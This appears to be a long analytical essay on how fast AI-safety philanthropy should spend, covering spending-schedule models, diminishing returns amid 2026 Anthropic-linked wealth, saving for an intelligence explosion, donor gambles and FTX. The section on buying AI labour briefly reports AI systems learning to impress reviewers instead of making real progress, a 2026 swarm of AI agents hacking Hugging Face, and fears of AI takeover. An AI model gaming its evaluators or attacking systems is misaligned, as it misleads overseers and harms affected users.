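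Saving is rarely the best plan when AGI is expected soon. Cook and Corlouer found an exception when the starting chance of success is only 0.1%, research and influence substitute easily for each other, and the discount rate is 0.5%. In that case, the funder should save for worlds where AGI arrives late, even with a 2030 median. That starting chance is also low enough for increasing returns to money. However, the funder must be able to afford to reach the steep part of the success curve within a few decades. Otherwise, Cook and Corlouer recommend steadier spending.

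Even when AGI is probably decades away, the funder should spend heavily at first if research can't easily replace influence and influence is quickly becoming more expensive. A funder who waits for the steep part of the curve may be unable to afford influence by then.

Cook and Corlouer estimated that actual spending in 2022 was at most 3% of capital a year and concluded that it should be at least 5%. They compared the best plan with spending a constant 4% a year. With a 2030 median, the best plan was 38% better for the easy problem, 39% better for the medium one and 12% better for the hard one. With a 2050 median, it was less than 2% better for the hard problem. On the flat part of the curve, timing hardly matters because money achieves little whenever the funder spends it.

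Uncertainty about the inputs makes the recommended rates less extreme. In a later simulation, which varied nearly all the inputs but used few samples, the best constant rate was 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes an earlier model of donors acting together, in which the best rate never exceeded 5% a year, even when AGI was expected early.

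Changes in the forecast of when AGI will arrive affect the spending plan only if they are large. In a follow-up, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) used the same model to consider a funder who is nearly certain of a forecast with a median of 2039, then becomes convinced of one with a median of 2027. Changing the spending plan to match raises utility by about 35% to 40%. Adjusting to the opposite change in forecast raises it by about 20%, and adjusting to shifts in confidence of less than ten percentage points adds almost nothing.

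### How reliable the model is

Cook and Corlouer based their inputs on the situation in October 2022. They started from about $32 billion of wealth committed to effective altruism, more than half of it belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt the following month. They assumed that about 15% of the total would go to AI safety, which they rounded down to $4 billion. Cook later said that an update should assume less money and earlier arrival dates for AGI. The first change would lower the recommended spending rate and the second would raise it. His view since then is that money will most likely be useless after AGI arrives, which favours giving faster.

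The model has about 40 inputs that users can set. Cook alone supplied the default values, after thinking about each for "at least five minutes", and sometimes for no longer than that. The inputs that matter most to the return curve are the exponents and the effect of existing research on the cost of new research. By default, existing research has no effect on this cost, because opposing influences might cancel out. A larger field can attract better people and divide problems into parts, but newcomers have more to learn and progress may depend on a few specialists.

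Cook and Corlouer's 90% confidence interval for this effect, α, runs from −1.5 to 1, which is wide enough to change the shape of the curve. If new research each year is x^0.3 × R^α, where x is the budget and R is the research accumulated so far, then research grows with the 0.3/(1 − α) power of the budget once new work greatly exceeds the starting stock. With α at 0.5, that power is 0.6, which allows increasing returns from a starting chance of up to 8%. With α at 0.7, the power is 1, and research is no longer concave in money. Their results show diminishing returns because they use a best guess for α, but their stated uncertainty doesn't exclude increasing returns.

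The exponents also stay constant over time. Cook and Corlouer thought that returns to spending probably diminished faster in 2022 than they would later, because funders had too few projects that could use large sums and too few people to assess them. If so, early grants that helped fill these gaps would have made later grants more productive. The model can't represent that benefit, so it may underestimate the value of early spending.

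Cook and Corlouer considered the treatment of outside research their model's biggest weakness. In the model, only the funder's money adds new research, although universities also produce some. Counting that work would raise the chance of success without any new grants, which would make increasing returns less likely and the funder's schedule less important. The model also assumes that spending can't delay AGI, so it leaves out one of the main things a funder might hope to achieve with influence.

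Cook and Corlouer also considered a "fire alarm", a short period in which the funder knows that AGI is about to arrive and can spend some of the remaining money. Being able to spend a tenth of that money over six months raised utility by 36%. But Trammell, who reviewed the model, found that the value of this late spending depended on the units used to measure money. The model gives late research spending an exponent of 0.05, which is meant to represent poor returns. If money is measured in millions, $100 million gives 1.3 with the late exponent and 4.0 with the normal one. If it is measured in billions, the same sum gives 0.9 with the late exponent and 0.5 with the normal one, so late spending looks better. Cook accepted the criticism but had not recalculated the results. The main spending rates assume no fire alarm, so this error doesn't affect them, but he had not yet worked through the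 other errors Trammell reported.

Every outcome in the model is either a success or a failure, as in the threshold argument. Cook and Corlouer suggested extending the model so that value also depends on how prepared people are, which could account for near misses. Giving partial preparedness some value would strengthen a poor funder's reasons to spend early, while harmful near misses would strengthen the case for saving.

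## Estimates of marginal returns as AI safety funding grows in 2026

Cook and Corlouer's $4 billion budget relied partly on a fortune that disappeared a month after they took their figures. Four years later, donors may have far more to give, but most of it again depends on one company, the AI developer Anthropic, whose founders and staff have pledged to give away a large part of their shares. If a modest fraction goes to AI safety, funders will be spending more than anyone in the field has experience with, and how quickly marginal value falls will matter much more than it did when budgets were small.

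### What funders spend and what donors have promised

Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. In 2025, its total giving to all causes was a little over $1 billion, a record for the organisation, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

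These are commitments, and a single grant can pay for several years of work, so yearly spending is probably lower. That may be one reason the 2024 figure is higher than McAleese's estimate of a little over $100 million worldwide. The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman estimated in spring 2026 that AI safety non-profits were using about $1 billion a year. He expected this to reach about $2 billion a year by the time Anthropic's shareholders could sell their shares freely.

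The promised money has grown even faster. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. Based on figures in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, that pledge was worth about $37.8 billion in February 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion. Anthropic priced its initial public offering at $83 a share on 18 November, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three ways Anthropic shares could reach charity. The values below use the offer price.

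| Channel | Approximate value | When the money can move |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, owned by the company | $70 billion | No timetable announced |
| Shares pledged by employees, plus Anthropic's matching gifts | $66 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | Mostly from mid to late 2027, if the founders keep their word |

The founders' pledges are not legally binding. All three amounts also rise and fall with the share price, which opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $81.91 on 24 November (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*). The first two channels were worth about $156 billion at $95 a share and about $135 billion at $81.91. Some of the founders' wealth is already in cash, since Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold more than $280 million of shares to the underwriters, according to The Straits Times'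 *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*.

Much of this money will not go to AI safety. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company's fund could make large donations to traditional non-profits, pay specific groups of people and help workers whose jobs AI disrupts. It adds that the company does its own safety research in-house. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that charities working on poverty, global health and animal welfare are also preparing for gifts from employees.

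Stein-Perlman put the total available for AI safety at almost $100 billion, mostly from Anthropic, but noted that another person whose judgement he considered reasonable would say about $40 billion. He used spring valuations, so the same pledges may be worth more after the listing. Both figures are far larger than $1 billion a year. In an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said he expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy for all causes if both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. If AI safety received only a tenth of that, its budget would still be several times its spring level.

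### Halving with each doubling

Stein-Perlman thought there was about 30 times more money than AI safety organisations could spend. Good opportunities remained, but he judged that a dollar spent on them would be several times less valuable than the average dollar already being spent. He expected marginal value to fall by about another half if funders doubled the rate of spending.

His first reason was that extra money goes to weaker people and organisations, because the strongest already have funding. His second was that it goes to less important projects. Even if everyone were equally skilled, a field would gain more by growing from zero to 100 researchers than from 900 to 1,000, because the first 100 choose the most important problems. Better training or recruitment could reduce the first effect but not the second.

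If marginal value halves with every doubling, it is inversely proportional to spending, which is the definition of logarithmic returns. Let s be yearly spending in billions of dollars, and let one unit of value be what $1 billion would add if every dollar did as much good as the marginal dollar does today. Marginal value is then 1/s, and raising spending from $1 billion to $30 billion a year adds

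ln(30) − ln(1) ≈ 3.4 units.

With constant returns, it would add 29. The average extra dollar therefore does about 12% as much good as the marginal dollar does now, and the last extra dollar does about 3% as much.

Stein-Perlman's guess covers one doubling of spending, and reaching $30 billion would take almost five, so a small error in the guess compounds. The table shows the effect of raising spending to $30 billion under different assumptions. The row with a 23% fall uses an Open Philanthropy staff member's estimate for GiveWell's top charities, given in reply to Trammell.

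| Fall in marginal value per doubling | Marginal value at $30 billion | Total value added |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1% | 2.1 |
| 50% (logarithmic) | 3% | 3.4 |
| 40% | 8% | 5.5 |
| 29% (square root) | 18% | 9.0 |
| 23% (GiveWell estimate) | 27% | 11.7 |
| None | 100% | 29 |

Every row except the last has diminishing returns, but the value of the money differs by a factor of more than five among those rows. A donor needs the number in the first column to know whether the field can use another $29 billion a year. For AI safety, the only estimates of that number are informed judgements.

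Stein-Perlman's estimate concerns yearly spending, whereas Cotton-Barratt's law applies to a field's cumulative total, which one year's budget changes much less. The estimated fall of half reflects the limited number of good researchers and proposals in any one year, so it may overstate the decline when organisations have time to plan for growth.

Because of those short-run limits, money achieves less when it is spent quickly. If yearly returns are logarithmic and the field would otherwise spend $1 billion a year, an extra $29 billion adds 3.4 units of return when funders spend it in one year. Spread evenly over three years it adds 7.1 units, and over ten years 13.6. Slower spending only helps if the work is still useful in the later years, so a funder who expects dangerous AI within three years can't count on the ten-year gain.

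### When capacity is worth more than money

Stein-Perlman's two estimates, that marginal grants are several times worse than the average and that marginal value halves with each doubling, fit together in a simple model. Suppose the yearly value of a field is

K × ln(1 + s/K),

where K stands for its capacity. Marginal value is 1 for the first dollar and has fallen to one half by the time spending reaches K. If K is $50 million and spending is $1 billion, the average dollar does about three times as much good as the marginal one, and doubling the budget cuts marginal value almost exactly in half.

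In this model, doubling capacity to $100 million while the budget stays at $1 billion adds as much value as raising the budget to $6 billion without expanding capacity. Capacity would include experienced managers, training programmes, research agendas and organisations that can supervise new staff. Doubling it would add more value when the budget is larger, about three times as much at $30 billion a year as at $1 billion. The expected Anthropic money therefore lowers the value of an ordinary marginal grant in later years and raises the value of any grant now that helps the field use that money.

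This is a good argument for building the field early, but it doesn't show that money can buy capacity at a reasonable price. In the model, paying up to $5 billion a year to double capacity would be worthwhile if the funder's only alternative were to expand the budget, but capacity might be limited by time and good judgement rather than money. Kumar Garg, who runs an organisation that matches donors with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard", as KSL reports.

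Preparation matters even for charities with unusually simple operations. GiveDirectly sends cash to poor households, which seems to have nearly constant returns, but recipients need mobile phones. Before the new donations came, the charity spent months looking for obstacles to rapid growth and raised investment to build a supply chain for phones. AI safety groups face more complicated obstacles, and most have less experience spending large sums.

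### What the growth in grants shows

Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments are on course to rise about sixfold in two years. If yearly returns were logarithmic and its grants were a constant share of the field's budget, the marginal dollar in 2026 would do about a sixth as much good as it did in 2024. Its figures show that it found recipients for the money, but not how good the marginal projects were.

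A funder might expand this quickly for at least three reasons. It might have found many more good proposals, perhaps because the field has matured. It might have lowered its standards because it expects other donors to arrive and wants to use its own money first. Or it might think the work has become more urgent. KSL reports that Berger said in July that Coefficient Giving could expand considerably, partly because current trends had made it want to give money away sooner. That suggests a change in when the organisation wants to spend, but reveals little about how fast returns diminish. However, Coefficient Giving states that it puts impact ahead of moving money when the two conflict, and it started Project Tailwind to encourage more ambitious new AI safety initiatives.

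Berger also argues that a fall in marginal value is not bad news. Donors fund the most cost-effective work first, so if the next life costs more to save, this is partly because they have already paid to save the lives that cost less. In AI safety, too, a low marginal value could mean either that funders have already paid for most of the valuable work or that they never found it. The decline in value per dollar would look the same in both cases, but funders would have done far more good in the first.

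Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) estimates the return on early donations to Timaeus, a group that studies how AI models change during training. Manifund gives selected people budgets to make charitable grants, and in August 2023 they gave $143,000 to Timaeus, which was then new and raised about $600,000 in total that year. In 2026 Timaeus merged into an organisation called Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. This was Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far and nearly as much as its entire AI safety budget for 2024. Manifund credited Timaeus with 20% of the grant, or $32 million, and so estimated a 53-fold return on the $600,000. It also judged the first donation to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, to be worth orders of magnitude more than a marginal donation today.

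The 53-fold figure measures how much money a project later attracted. If a dollar in 2026 did a sixth as much good as one in 2024, the $32 million of later funding would be worth only about nine times the original sum after adjusting for that decline. Manifund also chose Timaeus as its example after the project had succeeded, and acknowledged that it might be the best AI safety grant of 2023 by this measure. Donors in 2023 could not have reliably picked it out, so a fair estimate would include every early grant that led nowhere. Still, the history illustrates how one grant can raise the value of later ones, because without Timaeus's first year of work, Coefficient Giving would have had less to fund.

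### Saving for an intelligence explosion

If good uses for money are scarce now and later donors will have much more of it, donors must decide when to give. MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* that large philanthropists should keep most of their money invested and spend it during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems are rapidly improving AI. They described the work as early-stage research.

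They think that someone who takes advanced AI seriously should expect very high returns on investment, plausibly between 10 and 100 times, because market prices don't reflect how much AI will change. They also argue that money would still be useful after AGI arrives. Organisations grow slowly now because they have to hire people, but a funder could then buy the work of AI systems that fully substitute for people. Prices would change abruptly as thinking became cheap, and funders who adapted faster than large institutions might find very good bargains.

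Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* says MacAskill estimated in a draft that a large donor might give 5% of their present philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thinks the figure should be 30% to 50%. Its first argument is that future donors already hold AI shares, so their wealth will grow along with that of anyone who saves. In its example, a donor who gives $1 billion this year supplies half of all philanthropic funding. If the donor waits while everyone's investments grow tenfold, the $1 billion becomes $10 billion in a pool of $1 trillion a year.

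The argument's premise is that a donor's impact is proportional to their share of total funding, which is very nearly what logarithmic returns imply. In the table's scenario, a donor's investments grow tenfold by a later year, and only other people's spending changes how useful money is between now and then. The table compares the value of giving a small sum in that year with giving it today.

| Growth in other donors' yearly spending | Constant returns | Square-root returns | Logarithmic returns |
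|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Tenfold | 10 | 3.2 | 1 |
| Hundredfold | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Thousandfold | 10 | 0.3 | 0.01 |

With constant returns, the donor should always wait, because ten times as much money does ten times as much good. With logarithmic returns, waiting has no advantage if other donors' spending also grows tenfold, and it becomes a serious mistake if their spending grows by more. MacAskill and Davidson listed crowding out by new money as one consideration against their own position.

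Manifund's numbers are too extreme to settle the matter. Spending $1 trillion a year would far exceed all American charitable giving, which Canelakes reports was $617 billion in 2025. Anthropic's pledges, including the founders' share, are worth about $248 billion at the offer price, so they could not support $100 billion a year for long unless the shares kept rising. But under logarithmic returns, even an increase in AI safety spending from $1 billion to $30 billion a year would make a saved dollar worth a third as much as a dollar given now.

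### How the best share to give early depends on the curve

That comparison is for a donor who takes everyone else's spending as given. If all donors hold similar investments and would respond to the same arguments, it also makes sense to consider their money as a single budget. Divide it between the years up to 2029 and the years after. If returns are logarithmic in each period, a fraction x spent early is worth

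w₁ × ln(x) + w₂ × ln(g × (1 − x)),

where g is the growth of invested money and w₁ and w₂ are the importance of a given percentage increase in spending in each period. Because ln(g × (1 − x)) equals ln(g) + ln(1 − x), investment growth adds the same amount whatever x is. The best share to give early is therefore w₁/(w₁ + w₂), whether AI shares double or rise a hundredfold.

A funder who believes returns are logarithmic can recommend giving 5% by the end of 2029 only if they think spending after that date is 19 times as important as spending before it. Giving 30% implies that later spending is about 2.3 times as important, and giving 50% implies that the two periods are equally important. High investment returns, the most striking part of MacAskill and Davidson's argument, don't affect these ratios.

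Investment growth affects the best share of money to spend early if returns to safety spending diminish more slowly than logarithmically. With square-root returns and two equally important periods, the best early share is 1/(1 + g), where g is the factor by which investments grow. That share is 9% if investments grow tenfold, about 5% if twentyfold and 1% if a hundredfold. The dispute about AGI and the stock market therefore depends heavily on something nobody has measured, which is whether doubling the safety budget cuts marginal value by 50%, as with logarithmic returns, or by 29%, as with square-root returns.

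The weights depend on what people expect to happen. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, thinks money will be worth far less after an intelligence explosion begins, because humanity will either have lost already or be winning, with plenty of funding and few important decisions left. A participant quoted his view in the discussion of *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026). If he is right, w₂ is close to zero and funders should spend almost everything early. But someone who thinks, as MacAskill does, that surviving futures vary enormously in value has a reason to set w₂ higher, because people might decide which of those futures to aim for during an intelligence explosion.

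Manifund also argues that the two periods are connected, because giving now creates new organisations, which need time to work out what to do and to earn trust, and gives funders practice. MacAskill partly agrees. He distinguishes ordinary giving, investing to donate later, and spending now so that later giving can be larger and more effective, and says the last will often look best. Manifund replies that ordinary giving has much the same effect, since most grants to young organisations also prepare them for larger ones. They may therefore disagree less than the gap between 5% and 30% suggests, at least about grants that increase the field's capacity.

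Some work takes years whatever the budget. MacAskill worries that his argument would fail if learning to give well requires real-world experience that must happen in sequence, because no amount of thinking could speed it up. People who save for a long time may also change their values. To protect against this, MacAskill and Davidson discussed binding arrangements, such as irrevocably giving the money to an independent foundation.

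Forethought considers the case for waiting much weaker for small donors. One reason may be that a large donor's spending lowers the marginal value of their next grant, which makes other years more attractive, while a small donor's gift barely changes that value. Stein-Perlman also expects investments to do very well but, unlike Forethought, thinks the community as a whole should spend more now. He argues that most of the money is still locked in shares that its owners can't sell, so funding is scarcest now.

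### Buying AI labour

The usual limits on growth would matter much less if money could buy AI labour to do safety research. Stein-Perlman thought that buying such labour during an intelligence explosion was one of only two ways to spend almost unlimited sums that might work well. He was very uncertain, and warned that even if AI labour proves important, it may not be possible to spend $10 billion or more on it effectively.

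His other candidate was to buy control of distant galaxies after an intelligence explosion, if property rights survive and wealth can be exchanged for galaxies. This would have constant returns for someone who values outcomes in proportion to resources, because twice as many galaxies would be twice as good. He thought this would be worse than present safety grants even if a donor's investments grew a hundredfold as a share of world wealth, but that it might become competitive as those grants got worse.

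If one use of funding has constant returns, the marginal value of funding never falls below the value of that use. Suppose any amount could be spent on AI labour at a tenth of the value per dollar of today's marginal grant. Funders would then do best to spend up to about $10 billion a year on ordinary grants, the point at which their marginal value also falls to a tenth, and the rest on AI labour. Spending $30 billion a year would add 4.3 units of value, compared with 3.4 from ordinary grants alone, and spending $100 billion would add 11.3 compared with 4.6. Marginal returns would stop falling after the first $10 billion, but they would never rise.

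Even constant returns depend on removing both of Stein-Perlman's causes of diminishing returns, which are that additional people are less capable and additional projects are less important. If AI researchers are identical copies, the millionth is as capable as the first, but the copies would still have to work on less and less important projects. Returns would be constant only if there were also a large supply of equally good problems, or if the AI systems were able to find them.

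Inputs other than AI labour could limit progress. MacAskill and Davidson expect relative prices to shift when cognitive work is abundant, so chips, physical experiments and human judgement might become comparatively expensive. If AI can't speed up 10% of a research project, using ten times as much AI labour on the rest makes the project 5.3 times as fast, and using a hundred times as much makes it 9.2 times as fast. No amount can make it more than ten times as fast. This is also a reason to expect results to differ between fields. MacAskill and Davidson's list includes information security, interpretability (working out what happens inside AI models) and population ethics, and only some of these need experiments.

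Checking the work may be the hardest of these steps. Dai warns that AI systems may learn to impress people more easily than they learn to make real progress, and this concern is greater when a funder buys a million hours of their labour. People can check a mathematical proof or a program that must pass a test fairly easily, but they have no comparable test for an argument that a much more capable AI system will remain safe, since the decisive evidence may arrive only after someone builds it.

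Errors can also make constant returns negative. Suppose AI systems produce 100 safety results, of which 80 are right and add one point each. The other 20 are wrong but convincing, and each subtracts five points because a company relies on it. The total is minus 20 points, and buying ten times as much of the same work makes it minus 200. If human reviewers catch half the errors in the original 100 results, the total rises to plus 30. The value of further spending on AI labour therefore depends on whether reviewing keeps pace with it, and skilled reviewers are already scarce.

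The AI workers may also be unsafe themselves. In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to investigate. One was Redwood Research, which Smith says Coefficient Giving helped to start and still finances. It runs on a $36 million grant, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. That is far less than the billions that funders might spend on AI labour, and a large programme would need to pay for monitoring and containment as well as research. Manifund objects more broadly, because it suspects that waiting for more capable AI and then giving it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment amounts to letting AI take over.

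Manifund favours expanding the use of AI for good now, while people still have some control over AI. Funders who start with smaller sums would also learn which tasks AI systems do reliably and how much human checking each task needs. A donor who saves everything for the intelligence explosion would have to learn this while the systems are changing fastest.

AI labour could produce increasing returns if early work made later work cheaper. For example, AI systems might develop better tools for detecting their own mistakes, which would let people trust more of their output. Cook and Corlouer's best guess was that existing research has no effect on the cost of new research, but their estimate was for human researchers. A funder could look for this effect by recording how many hours of human review each useful result requires. If that number falls steadily as the programme grows, that weakens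 the usual reasons to expect diminishing returns, though the difficulty of choosing worthwhile problems could still limit what the money achieves.

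## Whether donors should gamble to reach a larger sum

If AI safety succeeds only once total spending reaches a threshold, a funder with too little money has a reason to gamble. Suppose success costs $10 billion, a funder has $2 billion, and nobody else is contributing. Spending the $2 billion would achieve nothing. A fair bet, which neither makes nor loses money on average, could give the funder a 20% chance of reaching $10 billion and succeeding. If other donors had already committed $7 billion, the funder would need only $3 billion, and a fair bet could give it a two-in-three chance of getting there.

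Moorhouse illustrated the idea with a smooth convex curve and a roulette wheel. A donor bets everything on red and either doubles the money or loses it all. An even chance of winning would make the bet fair, but on his curve a one-in-three chance is enough, because twice the money does three times as much good. In general, such a bet is worthwhile if the chance of winning is greater than the good done by the original sum divided by the good done by twice that sum.

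### How fair bets straighten the curve

Let V(x) be the value of spending x. A funder with a sum w, between a smaller sum a and a larger sum b, can make a fair bet that ends at b with probability (w − a)/(b − a) and otherwise at a. The expected value is

V(a) + (w − a) × [V(b) − V(a)]/(b − a).

As w changes, the bet's expected value traces a straight line between the points on the curve at a and b. If the curve is convex between those points, it lies below the line, so the funder does better by betting than by spending w directly. The table applies this to two of the invented fields from the introduction, the convex one and the one with an S-curve.

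| Funder has | Convex field: spend it | Convex field: bet for $40 million | S-curve: spend it | S-curve: bet for $30 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 4 | 22 | 8 | 25 |
| $20 million | 16 | 44 | 40 | 51 |
| $30 million | 40 | 66 | 76 | No bet needed |
| $40 million | 88 | No bet needed | 88 | No bet needed |

In both fields, the best sum to gamble for is the budget with the highest average value per dollar. If the funder has less than that, every extra $10 million adds the same expected value (22 points in the convex field and about 25 in the other) because it raises the chance of winning the bet. If the funder has more, they spend the money without betting, and returns diminish. Someone who can make fair bets of any size therefore never faces increasing returns.

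This result weakens the claim that small contributions are worthless below a threshold. If the threshold is known to be $10 billion, a gift of $1 million to a funder who gambles adds 0.01 percentage points to the chance of success, whether it is the first million or the last. A funder who has the $10 billion should stop gambling, because a further bet gains nothing.

Gambling may be a mistake if donors are uncertain where the threshold is. The table compares spending $2 billion with taking a one-in-five chance of $10 billion, using the same beliefs about the threshold as earlier.

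| Belief about the threshold | Spend $2 billion | Bet for $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be $10 billion | 0% | 20% |
| Bell-shaped around $10 billion | 0.4% | 10% |
| Equally likely anywhere up to $20 billion | 10% | 10% |
| Uniform in the logarithm, $0.1–100 billion | 43% | 13% |

With the last belief, the bet would lower the funder's chance of having enough money by about 30 percentage points, because $2 billion already has a fair chance of being enough.

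### What real bets cost

A European roulette wheel is nearly fair, since red wins 18 times in 37. A funder who started with $2 billion and kept betting on red, each time staking everything or just enough to reach $10 billion if that was less, would reach $10 billion 18.6% of the time, compared with 20% if the bets were fair. But no casino accepts a $2 billion stake. A large funder's available bets are mostly investments, such as buying shares with borrowed money or starting a company. These involve interest, fees and taxes, and trades that large may move the price.

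Gambles also take time to pay off. If a bet needs five years and there is a 30% chance that dangerous AI arrives first, the 20% chance of reaching the threshold falls to 14%. A donor who wins then has to buy $10 billion of work in whatever time is left, which may cost more than buying it gradually.

A bet can be useless if it wins when other donors' wealth also rises. Suppose the threshold is $10 billion, and other donors hold $8 billion of AI shares that are equally likely to rise or fall by half. If a funder holds $3 billion in cash, the total will be $15 billion or $7 billion, so there is a 50% chance of reaching the threshold. If the funder puts the $3 billion into the same shares, the total will be $16.5 billion or $5.5 billion, and the chance is still 50%. If the funder instead makes a fair bet that doubles the $3 billion when AI shares fall and loses it all when they rise, the total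 will be $10 billion or $12 billion, which reaches the threshold in both cases.

However, donors who are all far below a threshold may want correlated bets. If four donors with $500 million each bet on the same one-in-five outcome, they have a 20% chance of reaching $10 billion together. Four independent bets at the same odds would give them only a 0.16% chance of reaching that sum, because all four would have to win.

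AI progress affects both how much a donor's bet wins and how useful the money is. Christiano noted in *Risk aversion and investment for altruists* that money for reducing catastrophic risk is worth most in troubled times. A bet on AI companies may pay off in those times, when AI is advancing fast and the danger is greatest, but researchers would then have less time to use the money.

### Donor lotteries

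Small donors can sometimes avoid these drawbacks by betting against one another. In a donor lottery, 100 people might each contribute $1,000, and one person chosen at random decides where the $100,000 goes. Each has a 1% chance of directing 100 times as much money as they put in, so the bet is fair, and charities receive the same total as they would without the lottery.

Carl Shulman gave the reason for doing this in the same comment where he doubted that altruistic spending has increasing returns. Researching charities costs the same however much the donor gives. Suppose the research costs the equivalent of $2,000 and makes a donation 50% more effective. For a $1,000 gift, it would gain only $500, so it isn't worth doing. For a $100,000 gift, it would gain $50,000, or $48,000 after the cost. Each participant's $1,000 therefore does as much good on average as $1,480 given without research.

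The donor's returns rise faster than the sum given here, because choosing well takes the same work whatever the sum. The field's returns may diminish throughout, but this doesn't cancel the gain, because even the pooled sum is small next to the field's budget. A lottery can't raise the total above what its participants put in, so it can't bring a whole field closer to a threshold. It also has little benefit if everyone would have followed the same expert's advice anyway.

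### How far altruistic money is from linear

Gambling is also tempting if returns are constant, because any bet with better than fair odds then looks worthwhile. Tomasik argued that this reasoning is roughly right for large charities that can easily expand, but he recommended caution for small, new ones.

He guessed that $1 billion would be worth at most 300 to 500 times as much to him as $1 million, since he would have to find hundreds of excellent charities or rely on staff who chose less well. On that guess, a fair one-in-a-thousand chance of turning $1 million into $1 billion is a bad bet, and the odds would have to be at least two to three times better to make it worthwhile. If the curvature of returns were a constant 0.38, Open Philanthropy's figure for GiveWell's top charities, $1 billion would be worth only about 72 times as much as $1 million, and he would need about a one-in-72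 chance of winning.

Tomasik also noted that other donors give less in a crash, so a donor who still has money then faces less competition. In 2008–09, donations to Yale fell by 28% while the stock market fell by 38%. He doubted that the effect was large and still thought altruists should take much more risk than most investors. But he advised two altruists who want to found companies to work on different ones. If each company has a 3% chance of producing $10 million, working separately nearly doubles the chance that at least one succeeds, and that chance matters most if money beyond $10 million is worth much less.

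### The FTX case

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, became the best-known defender of the view that money for charity has nearly constant returns. In an interview with 80,000 Hours (2022), he discussed why he had chosen such a risky way to raise money. The episode's description illustrated his position with a choice between a guaranteed $1 billion and a 10% chance of $15 billion. The gamble is worth $1.5 billion on average, so a donor whose returns were constant would take it.

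*Risk neutrality in EA* (2022) quotes an earlier argument by 80,000 Hours that ten times as much money doesn't make a person ten times happier, but helping ten people is roughly ten times as good as helping one. This is plausible as a moral claim, but it doesn't settle whether ten times as much money helps ten times as many people. The choice between $1 billion and a chance of $15 billion depends on the answer.

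The journalist Matt Yglesias criticised the description for this reason. Wiblin (2022), who had conducted the interview, agreed in *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving*, and said he had written the description in a confusing way that made Bankman-Fried's views sound like his own. Wiblin also says that returns fall below linear sooner in niche causes such as longtermism than in global poverty, especially when donors give billions.

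A commenter on Wiblin's piece still favoured the gamble. If the marginal value of money falls steadily as the $15 billion is spent, the certain $1 billion is better only if the last dollar does less than about a third as much good as the first. The commenter didn't expect so steep a fall, because Open Philanthropy's standard for global health grants had changed little when its funds changed a lot.

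With logarithmic returns, the gamble is better only if more than about $11.5 billion of other money serves the same purpose. The same commenter put the effective altruism movement's total wealth at about $60 billion before the crash in crypto and technology shares and about $20 billion after it. On either figure, the gamble is reasonable for someone who would spread the money over all the movement's causes. For someone interested only in AI safety, with the $4 billion that Cook and Corlouer assumed, the certain $1 billion is worth over 40% more than the gamble.

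Repeated bets are harder to defend. According to *Risk neutrality in EA*, Bankman-Fried also accepted bets like those in the St Petersburg paradox, where someone who keeps staking everything at favourable odds will almost certainly end with nothing. If each bet has a 51% chance of doubling the money and otherwise loses it all, ten bets raise the average outcome by 22% but leave a 0.12% chance of having any money left. The threshold argument doesn't support betting in this way, because it implies that donors should stop once they reach the threshold.

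FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the entire staff of its Future Fund, which made grants to reduce long-term risks, resigned. A single outcome can't show whether a gamble was wise. Bankman-Fried had also committed fraud, and any calculation of what a donor's own money achieves leaves out the losses of people who never agreed to bet. The collapse does illustrate the problem of correlation. Crypto and technology shares had fallen in the same year, including shares in Meta and the software company Asana, on which Open Philanthropy's main donors relied. The movement therefore lost much of its other funding at about the same time as it lost Bankman-Fried's.

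### Trammell's case for caution

Trammell once argued for aggressive investment, but changed his mind after the collapse. In *Against much financial risk tolerance*, he assumes that donors should maximise the expected amount of good, so his case for caution depends entirely on how the value of money changes. He starts from what ordinary investors do. The conventional household portfolio is 60% stocks and 40% bonds, while large American foundations hold about 70% equity, 10% cash and bonds, and 20% other assets.

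The usual argument for more risk uses a formula by the economist Robert Merton:

share of wealth in stocks = (return on stocks − return on safe assets) / (curvature × variance of stock returns).

Suppose stocks return five percentage points a year more than safe assets, with a volatility of 16% (a variance of 0.0256). An investor whose benefit from money grows logarithmically (a curvature of 1) should then borrow to hold 195% of their wealth in stocks. With a curvature of 0.38, they should hold over 500%. The conventional 60% in stocks corresponds to a curvature of about 3.3.

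Other evidence, such as how much people save, suggests that their curvature is only moderately above 1. Some conclude that most people are too cautious, but Trammell thinks the formula leaves out real downsides of taking risks. Stock prices crash more often than they make equally large jumps upwards. People also suffer from adjusting to less money, and so do charities, which have to move to smaller offices and dismiss staff when they lose funding. He adds that a cause's future donors are a risky asset, since philanthropic fashions change and many new donors are founders of technology companies.

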